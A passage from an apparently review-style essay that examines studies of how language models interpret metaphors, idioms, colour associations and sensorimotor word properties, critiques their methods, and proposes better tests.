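They then asked the models whether sentences contained metaphors, before and after making the sentences ungrammatical. GPT-4 found the metaphor in 35% of the original sentences and in 44% after the researchers replaced the key word with a related one of the wrong part of speech, as when "appealed" became "complainant" in "The council complainant by case stated". DeepSeek R1 went from 29% to 46%. The models evidently treat ungrammaticality as a cue for metaphor. But every sentence in the set contains a metaphor, so a model that answers "metaphor" more often scores higher, whatever the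 cause. The low scores on the original sentences are also weaker evidence against the models than they appear, because identifying metaphors by a linguist's standards is a different skill from understanding them, and few English speakers would notice that "appealed" is a metaphor.

The most striking failure in Ye and colleagues' study is probably a fault in the test. They built multiple-choice questions from Fig-QA, each with four possible meanings. For "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue", one answer says that the blanket doesn't keep the speaker warm, and the other three say in different words that it does. All seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek R1, scored between 46% and 52%. Ye and colleagues call this close to chance, but guessing among four answers would give 25%. GPT-4o scored 51%, although it did about as well as people in Owers and colleagues' test on the same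 dataset. It seems unlikely that GPT-4o would fail to tell a warm blanket from a cold one half the time, and even less likely that such different models would all fail equally often. The cause is more likely something in how the researchers built or scored the questions.

They also measured how far a model's own interpretation was from human ones. They turned sentences into vectors and measured the distance from the model's interpretation to the plane through the vectors for a literal paraphrase and the human interpretations of the two opposite metaphors. One large distance came from a real mistake. For "The monks had the honor of a lawyer", which the human author meant as an insult to lawyers, the model wrote that the monks "had the privilege of legal representation", choosing the wrong sense of "honor" and missing the comparison. But the plane runs through both opposite meanings, so a model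 that reversed a metaphor's meaning could still end up close to it. The measure therefore detects off-topic interpretations better than wrong ones that stay on topic.

### Comparing models' ratings with people's

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) used ratings instead of questions with right and wrong answers. Students and models rated 240 sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was positive, loud or concerning. The researchers wrote or collected the sentences, which included idioms, sarcasm, jokes and Gen Z slang, and altered half of them so that they lost their point.

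The researchers compared the ratings in two ways. The first is the correlation between human and model ratings, which was 0.76 overall for GPT-4. The second asks whether people and the model see the same sentences as similar. It treats a sentence's 40 ratings as a point in space and measures the distance between every two sentences. An example with two questions and invented ratings shows the difference:

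| Sentence | People: positive | People: concerning | Literal-minded model: positive | Literal-minded model: concerning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a leg today! | 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| I broke my arm. | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

For people, the distance between the sentences is 8.5 (the square root of 6² + 6²). For the model, it is only 2.2, because the model treats the good wish as another injury. GPT-4's distances correlated at 0.64 with the human ones, a lower correlation than for the ratings themselves. Idioms and slang were among the weaker categories for most models. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from differently organized representations, and that larger models are no closer to people.

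The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. The researchers averaged the ratings of about 28 students for each sentence, which evens out individual quirks, but used only one set of ratings from each model. They compared the models with how well one half of the students agreed with the other half, but a fairer standard is how well a single student agrees with the rest. The researchers also report the agreement between the two halves as 0.95 to 1.00 in one study and 0.75 to 0.85 in the other, although the studies differed only in the prompts given to the models. It is therefore unclear how far GPT-4 was from the human level.

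There is also little evidence about the effect of model size. The study compared three versions of Gemma, with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, and found mixed results. The newest, Gemma 4, was the closest to people on sarcasm and slang, but similarity on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series. The ratings also don't measure whether a model knows what an idiom means. A person can understand "Do not cry over spilled milk" and still disagree with others about how loud it is.

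### A signal for metaphor inside the model

Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, looked inside seven instruction-tuned models for a general representation of metaphor. They asked each model to label short sentences of one form, such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", as literal or metaphorical. As in Boguraev and colleagues' work on filler-gap dependencies, they copied vectors from one sentence into the other to see which of them changed the answer. The important vectors were at the word that differed, the last word of the prompt, and the full stop at the end of the sentence, where the model seems to sum up what it has read.

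They then searched for a small part of that vector, 16 or 32 dimensions out of thousands, that would switch the label when copied. Copying it switched the label for 64% to 84% of new sentences, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the part they found using adjectives from eight domains, such as temperature, depth and taste, worked better in every domain than a part trained on that domain alone. For depth, the success rates were 91% and 34%. The combined search had more training data, but with equal amounts in Gemma 2 9B, it still did at least as well in six of the eight domains. This suggests that models have something like a general signal that a phrase is meant figuratively.

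The signal also affects what a model writes. After "The pavement was icy. The meaning of 'icy' is:", Llama 3.1 8B normally wrote "extremely cold and slippery". When the researchers pushed its vectors in the metaphorical direction, it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". Across the models, such pushes turned 12% to 52% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, and pushes in the opposite direction turned 3% to 28% of metaphorical explanations into literal ones. Another model judged the results. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and agreed with it 79% of the time.

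The new text uses "unfriendly", a figurative sense of "icy" that dictionaries list but that makes no sense for a pavement. A person asked to read "The pavement was icy" as a metaphor would have to think of something that a pavement could stand for, but the model just switched to the adjective's other stored meaning. This seems to closely resemble looking up an idiom, with a signal that helps select the entry, and it doesn't show that the model can work out a comparison between two things.

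Li and colleagues may not have tested for that ability, since most of their adjectives are conventional metaphors. In another task, the models judged paraphrases of more creative metaphors as apt or inapt, such as "The puzzle is difficult" for "The puzzle is rocket science". They scored 70% to 86%, and the researchers could also change many of the answers by pushing the vectors toward "apt" or "inapt".

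The models without instruction tuning did too poorly on these tasks to be studied, so the experiments don't show whether a model develops such a signal from text alone. Their poor performance doesn't prove that they lack the ability, just as failing to answer questions about grammar doesn't prove that a base model hasn't learned grammar.

The evidence for recall is strong for idioms and conventional metaphors, and recall is the right way to understand those. For new metaphors, the better models choose the right meaning about as often as people do, and most studies that question this use tests that a competent reader might also fail. Nobody has settled how much of this ability comes from predicting text. A decisive test would use metaphors that people wrote after the models' training ended, grouped so that the same comparison means something different each time. "The computer is a turtle"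 is about speed, but "The family firm is a turtle that has outlived every rival" is about long life. Models and people would explain each metaphor in their own words, and judges would mark the explanations without knowing which came from models. The researchers would give large base models a few solved examples first. If base models did as well as people, and their scores fell no more than people's as the metaphors became more unusual, they would have learned to interpret from prediction. If only tuned and reasoning models succeeded, much of the ability would come from the later training. If all the models kept giving the turtle's most familiar trait whatever the sentence required, the critics would be right that models rely on association.

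## Whether missing sensory experience shows in figurative language

Conceptual metaphor theory predicts that a learner without a body will have the most trouble with new metaphors that depend on taste, touch and movement. Suppose someone calls a sudden silence on the phone "a missing stair", comparing it to the lurch you feel when you step down onto a stair that isn't there. People who have felt that lurch understand at once, but a model can understand only if someone has written about it. People can usually describe the sensations they use in metaphors, though, so the prediction depends on how much of what people feel gets into writing.

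### What text conveys about the senses

Psychologists have collected people's ratings of thousands of words, and models can rate the same words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used two such collections. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on properties such as how pleasant or abstract they are. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each thing through six senses, including the sense of the body's own state, and through movements of five parts of the body. For example, a rater might say how much they experience a flower by smelling it, or with their torso.

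Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions for the 4,442 words that both collections contain. ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. Because people's ratings differ, they checked whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agree with each other.

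| Ratings | All four models: agreed as well as a person would | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seven non-sensory properties | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 |
| Six senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movements of five body parts | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models' ratings of words match people's most closely on non-sensory properties, less closely on the senses, and least closely on movements. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, or that one can learn them only by making them. But GPT-4 had all six successes on senses and movements. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.76 for touch, compared with 0.64 for how exciting a word is, a property that doesn't depend on any particular sense.

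They also compared the distances between words, as Bollepally and colleagues did for figurative sentences. For OpenAI's two models, similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for non-sensory properties, but about 0.21 lower for movements. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movements. Both companies' models are therefore weak on movements, but weakness on the senses depends much more on the model.

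A poor rating may also mean that a model has the information but doesn't turn it into the right number. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. The model's similarity to people, again measured by distances between words, rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised its similarity on the English words to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's similarity on movements also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

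The training supplied only numbers, not sensory experience. To rate words outside the training set, the model must already have had information that predicts how people experience them. Much of the original gap therefore seems to lie in how the model used that information. This doesn't show that text alone is enough, because GPT-4o-mini also accepts images and the ratings came from people with senses. Taste improved less than most other ratings, with its correlation rising from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to people giving nearly all words a low taste score, which left the model little to learn from.

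### Which properties belong to a thing

A metaphor also depends on which facts about a thing are characteristic of it. "Her lawyer is a shark" doesn't mean that the lawyer lives in an aquarium, although many sharks do. Researchers study this knowledge with generics, which are statements about a kind of thing, such as "tigers are striped" and "cars have radios". Both are true, but only the tiger has its feature because of the kind of thing it is.

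"Airplanes have wings" and "Airplanes have passengers" have the same grammatical form, so the form doesn't show which property airplanes have because they are airplanes. The psychologist Prasada and others have argued that people therefore can't learn this distinction from associations and must have a built-in sensitivity to it. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) tested this argument in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, in which 84 people rated 208 generics from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and 2.6 when the question was whether airplanes have wings *because* they are airplanes. With the same change, "Airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6.

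For six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, one study measured how close the vector for a thing, such as "airplanes", was to the vector for a property, such as "have wings". These models separated characteristic properties from other properties mostly because the characteristic ones are also more common. The study also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings. After controlling for how common each property is, GPT-3.5's ratings barely distinguished the two kinds (t = 2.05, where about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance), while GPT-4's distinguished them clearly (t = 5.18).

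Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan conclude that a learner can in principle get this distinction from language alone. Their evidence suggests this but doesn't quite establish it. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and later on human feedback. The older and newer models were also tested differently, so model size may not fully explain the difference.

Newer models make the distinction too. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested twelve instruction-tuned models, two of them reasoning models. All twelve rated properties like laying eggs, for ducks, as more characteristic than properties like having a radio, for cars. Abassy and colleagues also compared the models with a formula that Ryu and colleagues had fitted to people's judgments:

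$$A=-1.81+0.04P+1.16C-0.01(P\times C)$$

People accept generics such as "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. This is because the acceptability of a generic (A, from −3 to +3) depends on two factors. One is the percentage chance that a member of the kind has the property (P). The other is cue validity (C), which is how strongly the property suggests that kind and not another, also from −3 to +3. Each extra point of C adds 1.16 − 0.01P to A, which is 1.06 points if 10% of the kind have the property but only 0.26 if 90% do. The models weighed P and C in much the same way as people, though less clearly.

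The models responded differently from people to statements about dangerous or otherwise striking properties. People accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do, and one explanation is that we need little evidence to generalize about a danger. The models rated such properties as striking, but this didn't make them more willing to accept the statements. Abassy and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings depended mostly on whether they judged a statement to be factually accurate, which is a simpler explanation than the models' lack of experience with disease.

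### Metaphors of colour

The most direct test of the prediction about metaphor concerns colour. In *Statistical or Embodied?*, Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) surveyed people with ordinary colour vision, colourblind people and painters, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025) reports that they recruited more than 500 men with ordinary vision and more than 150 colourblind men. They used GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, and asked it each question more than 100 times.

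The participants chose which of 12 colours best and least matched a word. Unlike "blood", most of the words had no obvious colour. They included emotions, academic subjects, the numbers one to five and made-up words such as "gricker". Between 20% and 40% of people chose the same colour for a given word, compared with 8% by chance. Blue was the most common choice for "math". The colourblind men gave much the same answers as the men who saw colour normally, which suggests that people don't need ordinary colour vision to learn colour associations.

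GPT-3.5's answers were also consistent, and it too chose blue for "math", but overall its choices were further from those of both groups than the groups' choices were from each other. For the opposite of "math", people most often chose pink, while the model chose purple. Guilbeault argues in AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026) that colourblind people would resemble the model if they relied on word statistics alone. On this view, they resemble people who see colour because they too have bodies, with which they feel emotions, hear, and see some colours or at least shades of grey.

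This is a reasonable reading, but GPT-3.5 may differ from the colourblind men for reasons other than sight. The men grew up talking with other people, whereas the model learned from an enormous amount of written text. Some of the disagreements are also poor evidence about sight. People usually chose grey for "gricker" and the model chose green, but both colour words start with "gr", like the made-up word, so spelling could explain either answer.

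The colourblind men are also a weak test of what happens without a sense, because most of them see a good deal of colour. People blind from birth are a better test. *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind* reports that they understood conventional visual metaphors as well as sighted people did. However, they might have known each metaphor's figurative meaning as a second meaning of the word, as people know idioms, so this doesn't show that they could interpret a new metaphor.

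Painters provide the best evidence that experience matters. *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?*, from Neuroscience News, reports that they were better than other people at interpreting new metaphors such as "it was a very pink party". The study's abstract claims only that painters were the most likely to understand new colour metaphors *using embodied reasoning*. Someone can explain a metaphor through the look and feel of a colour without interpreting it more accurately. Painters also read, talk and think about colour more than most people, so some of their advantage could have come through words.

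GPT-3.5 could sensibly explain why a party might be called pink, saying that the colour is "often associated with happiness, love, and kindness". But it often failed with new metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy", and when asked to reverse its own associations. The reversal task has no right answer, since "math" has no true opposite, so the researchers could only compare the model's answers with what most people chose. The task also takes reasoning, and GPT-3.5 reasoned poorly about many subjects unrelated to the senses. Its failures there could therefore reflect either a lack of colour experience or an inability to reason with what it knew.

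A newer model, GPT-4, came closer to people on colour associations. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026), people and GPT-4 rated how strongly they associated each of 71 colours with each of 70 concepts, from "carrot" to "justice". People saw patches of colour, while GPT-4 got hex codes, the six-character labels web pages use for colours, such as #FFFFFF for white. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.71 on average, well short of the 0.93 correlation between two halves of the human group. The model did worst on concepts without a distinctive colour, about which people also agreed less.

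Text can carry visual information that nobody has put into sentences, for example in hex codes. A web page about carrots may contain the code for a particular orange, so a model can learn which shades go with which subjects without seeing them. The GPT-4 result isn't a pure test of learning from text, since GPT-4 also learned from images. But the associations of Qwen3, a text-only model with 4 billion parameters, also correlated with people's, at 0.39. Both figures measure only associations, and understanding a metaphor takes more than that. To understand "the meeting made him burgundy", a reader has to decide whether burgundy suggests anger, embarrassment or wine.

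### Things one can touch and actions one can perform

Two studies of metaphor and the body seem to contradict each other. In one, models did not account for a property that depends on touch and movement. In the other, larger models did better on metaphors that involved the body more.

Mangiaterra, Barattieri di San Pietro and colleagues (2025), in *On choosing the vehicles of metaphors without a body*, gave models a task that people had done before. The task is to complete a metaphor such as "Boredom is a ..." by choosing one of 48 concrete nouns. Two properties of the nouns matter:

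- **How easily the body can interact with the thing.** People can handle an umbrella but not a volcano.
- **How many words have similar meanings.** Researchers estimate this from patterns of word use. "Butterfly" has many close neighbours in meaning, and "lighthouse" has few.

People preferred nouns that had few neighbours in meaning and named things the body can't easily interact with, as in "Boredom is a cloud". This is perhaps because a word with fewer associations leaves less to discard when they work out the metaphor. The researchers tested four versions of GPT-2 by measuring how probable each noun was after a phrase such as "Boredom is a". Three versions also preferred nouns with few neighbours in meaning, and the smallest did so for some topics. None of the four showed any effect of how easily the body can interact with the thing. They gave high probabilities to both "Boredom is a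 vacuum" and "Persuasion is an eagle".

GPT-2 is a base model, so this study tests only what a model learns from predicting text. However, the largest version has just 1.5 billion parameters, and the models weren't told that they were making a metaphor. The study might also have missed a small effect, since it used only 12 nouns of each type. Even the preference for nouns with few neighbours barely passed the usual significance threshold, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.036. Mangiaterra and colleagues don't think size is the explanation, since other studies have found similar weaknesses in larger models. They cite one in which ChatGPT did better on metaphors about a person's psychology than on metaphors about physical features, as conceptual metaphor theory predicts.

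By contrast, Wicke (2023), in *LMs stand their Ground*, found that larger language models chose the right paraphrase of a metaphor more often when the meaning of its verb involved the human body more. He tested models from about 125 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3) on 1,438 items from Fig-QA, the test of creative metaphors with two possible paraphrases. Each item contained a verb that people had rated from 1 to 7 for how much its meaning involves the body. "Dances" in "She dances like a turtle" is rated 6.50, and "faded" in "The pants were as faded as the memory of pogs" is rated 2.36. Wicke also checked whether the verbs' length, frequency or concreteness, or the age at which people learn them, explained the result, and concluded that they didn't.

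This result is weaker evidence about missing experience than it seems, because the rating often applies to the literal part of the metaphor. In "She dances like a turtle", the woman really does dance, and the rating doesn't cover the turtle, which is the figurative part. So the test shows that larger models do well with sentences about bodily actions, but not that they do well when they have to draw on bodily experience to understand something else, as with the missing stair.

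The two studies can therefore both be right. People write constantly about dancing, kicking and eating, so a large model has plenty of text to learn from about what it means to dance badly. Whether the thing in a metaphor is easy to physically pick up affects which metaphor sounds best much more subtly, and people may not be aware of the effect. A model could miss it and still interpret nearly every metaphor correctly. That would be a real difference from people, but a smaller one than failing to understand metaphors.

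### Whether images help

If missing sensory experience is the problem, models that also learn from images should do better, at least where sight is concerned. Xu and colleagues found some evidence that they do. GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's, and it improved more on properties more closely tied to sight, such as how easy something is to imagine. How closely a property is tied to sight explained about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

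GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its use of images, though. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. If so, a model doesn't need images to produce ratings that good. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) reports that models trained on images were no better than other models at rating how strongly people experience things by sight.

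Pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they learned from images give a fairer comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the colour associations of the image-trained version of Qwen3 had a correlation of 0.50 with people's, compared with 0.39 for the text-only version. However, they showed the image-trained version the actual colours, so it had an advantage during the test as well as in training.

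Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested whether learning from images helps models on a text-only test. They compared 30 models, including four pairs of a text model and a model built on it that also learned from images. Some of the 1,400 multiple-choice questions concern sight, such as whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Others concern hearing, touch, taste and smell, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it.

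| Text model | Sight questions, text only | Sight questions, with images | Other senses, text only | Other senses, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 32.6% | 35.3% | 52.4% | 57.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.4% | 35.9% | 71.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 39.9% | 41.7% | 73.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 52.8% | 54.5% | 86.3% | 87.5% |

Models trained on images scored only 2.3 points higher on average across all questions. Model size mattered far more, and Qwen2 72B beat Qwen2 7B by about 13 points with or without image training. Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that current models understand embodied knowledge poorly and that images don't help much. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69% overall, compared with 86% for people.

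Nearly all of the gap between people and models is in the questions about sight, where people scored 85.2% and the best model 61.1%. On hearing, touch, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.6%, GPT-4o 91.0% and people 88.0%. Qwen2 72B, which was trained only on text, scored 86.3%. The human figures come from only seven graduate students, so small differences mean little. One would expect the opposite pattern if models lacked whatever their training left out, since several of the leading models had been trained on images but none on tastes or smells.

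Among the sight questions, models did worst on those about shapes and positions, not colour. One question was which way the opening of the bottom half faces if you cut the number 3 in half horizontally. The correct answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered up. A person solves this by picturing the number and cutting it. A model needs some substitute for that picture, and ordinary captioned photographs may not provide one. The difficulty could come as much from spatial reasoning as from missing sensory experience, and the models that did best here date from 2024, before most developers trained their models to reason at length.

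Another of their tests suggests that some errors come from distributional learning itself. A model passed an item if its vector for a word was closer to a synonym's than to an opposite's. Scores ranged from 50% to 72%, and many models placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened". Opposites occur in similar sentences, because people say both that tea is sweet and that it isn't, so a learner that relies on context alone will tend to place them close together. Images did help CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. It scored highest of all the models on visual words, at 75%, but well below BERT on the other senses.

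These comparisons of models with and without images cover ratings, colours and factual questions, so they don't show how images affect a model's handling of metaphor. Good knowledge of how things look also doesn't guarantee that a model will pick the relevant feature in a new comparison.

Researchers could test this by asking people to write two groups of new metaphors that human readers find equally hard. One group would depend on taste, touch or movement, like the missing stair, and the other on facts that anyone can look up, like the slowness of turtles. Large base models, reasoning models, matched models trained with images, and people born without sight or smell would then explain both groups. If the models did worse than people only on the sensory metaphors, and training in reasoning didn't close the gap, that would be strong evidence that they lack something text doesn't provide. The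 evidence would be stronger if people missing a sense had the same trouble with metaphors about that sense. If text-only models explained both groups as well as people did, that would show that explaining the sensory metaphors doesn't require a body.
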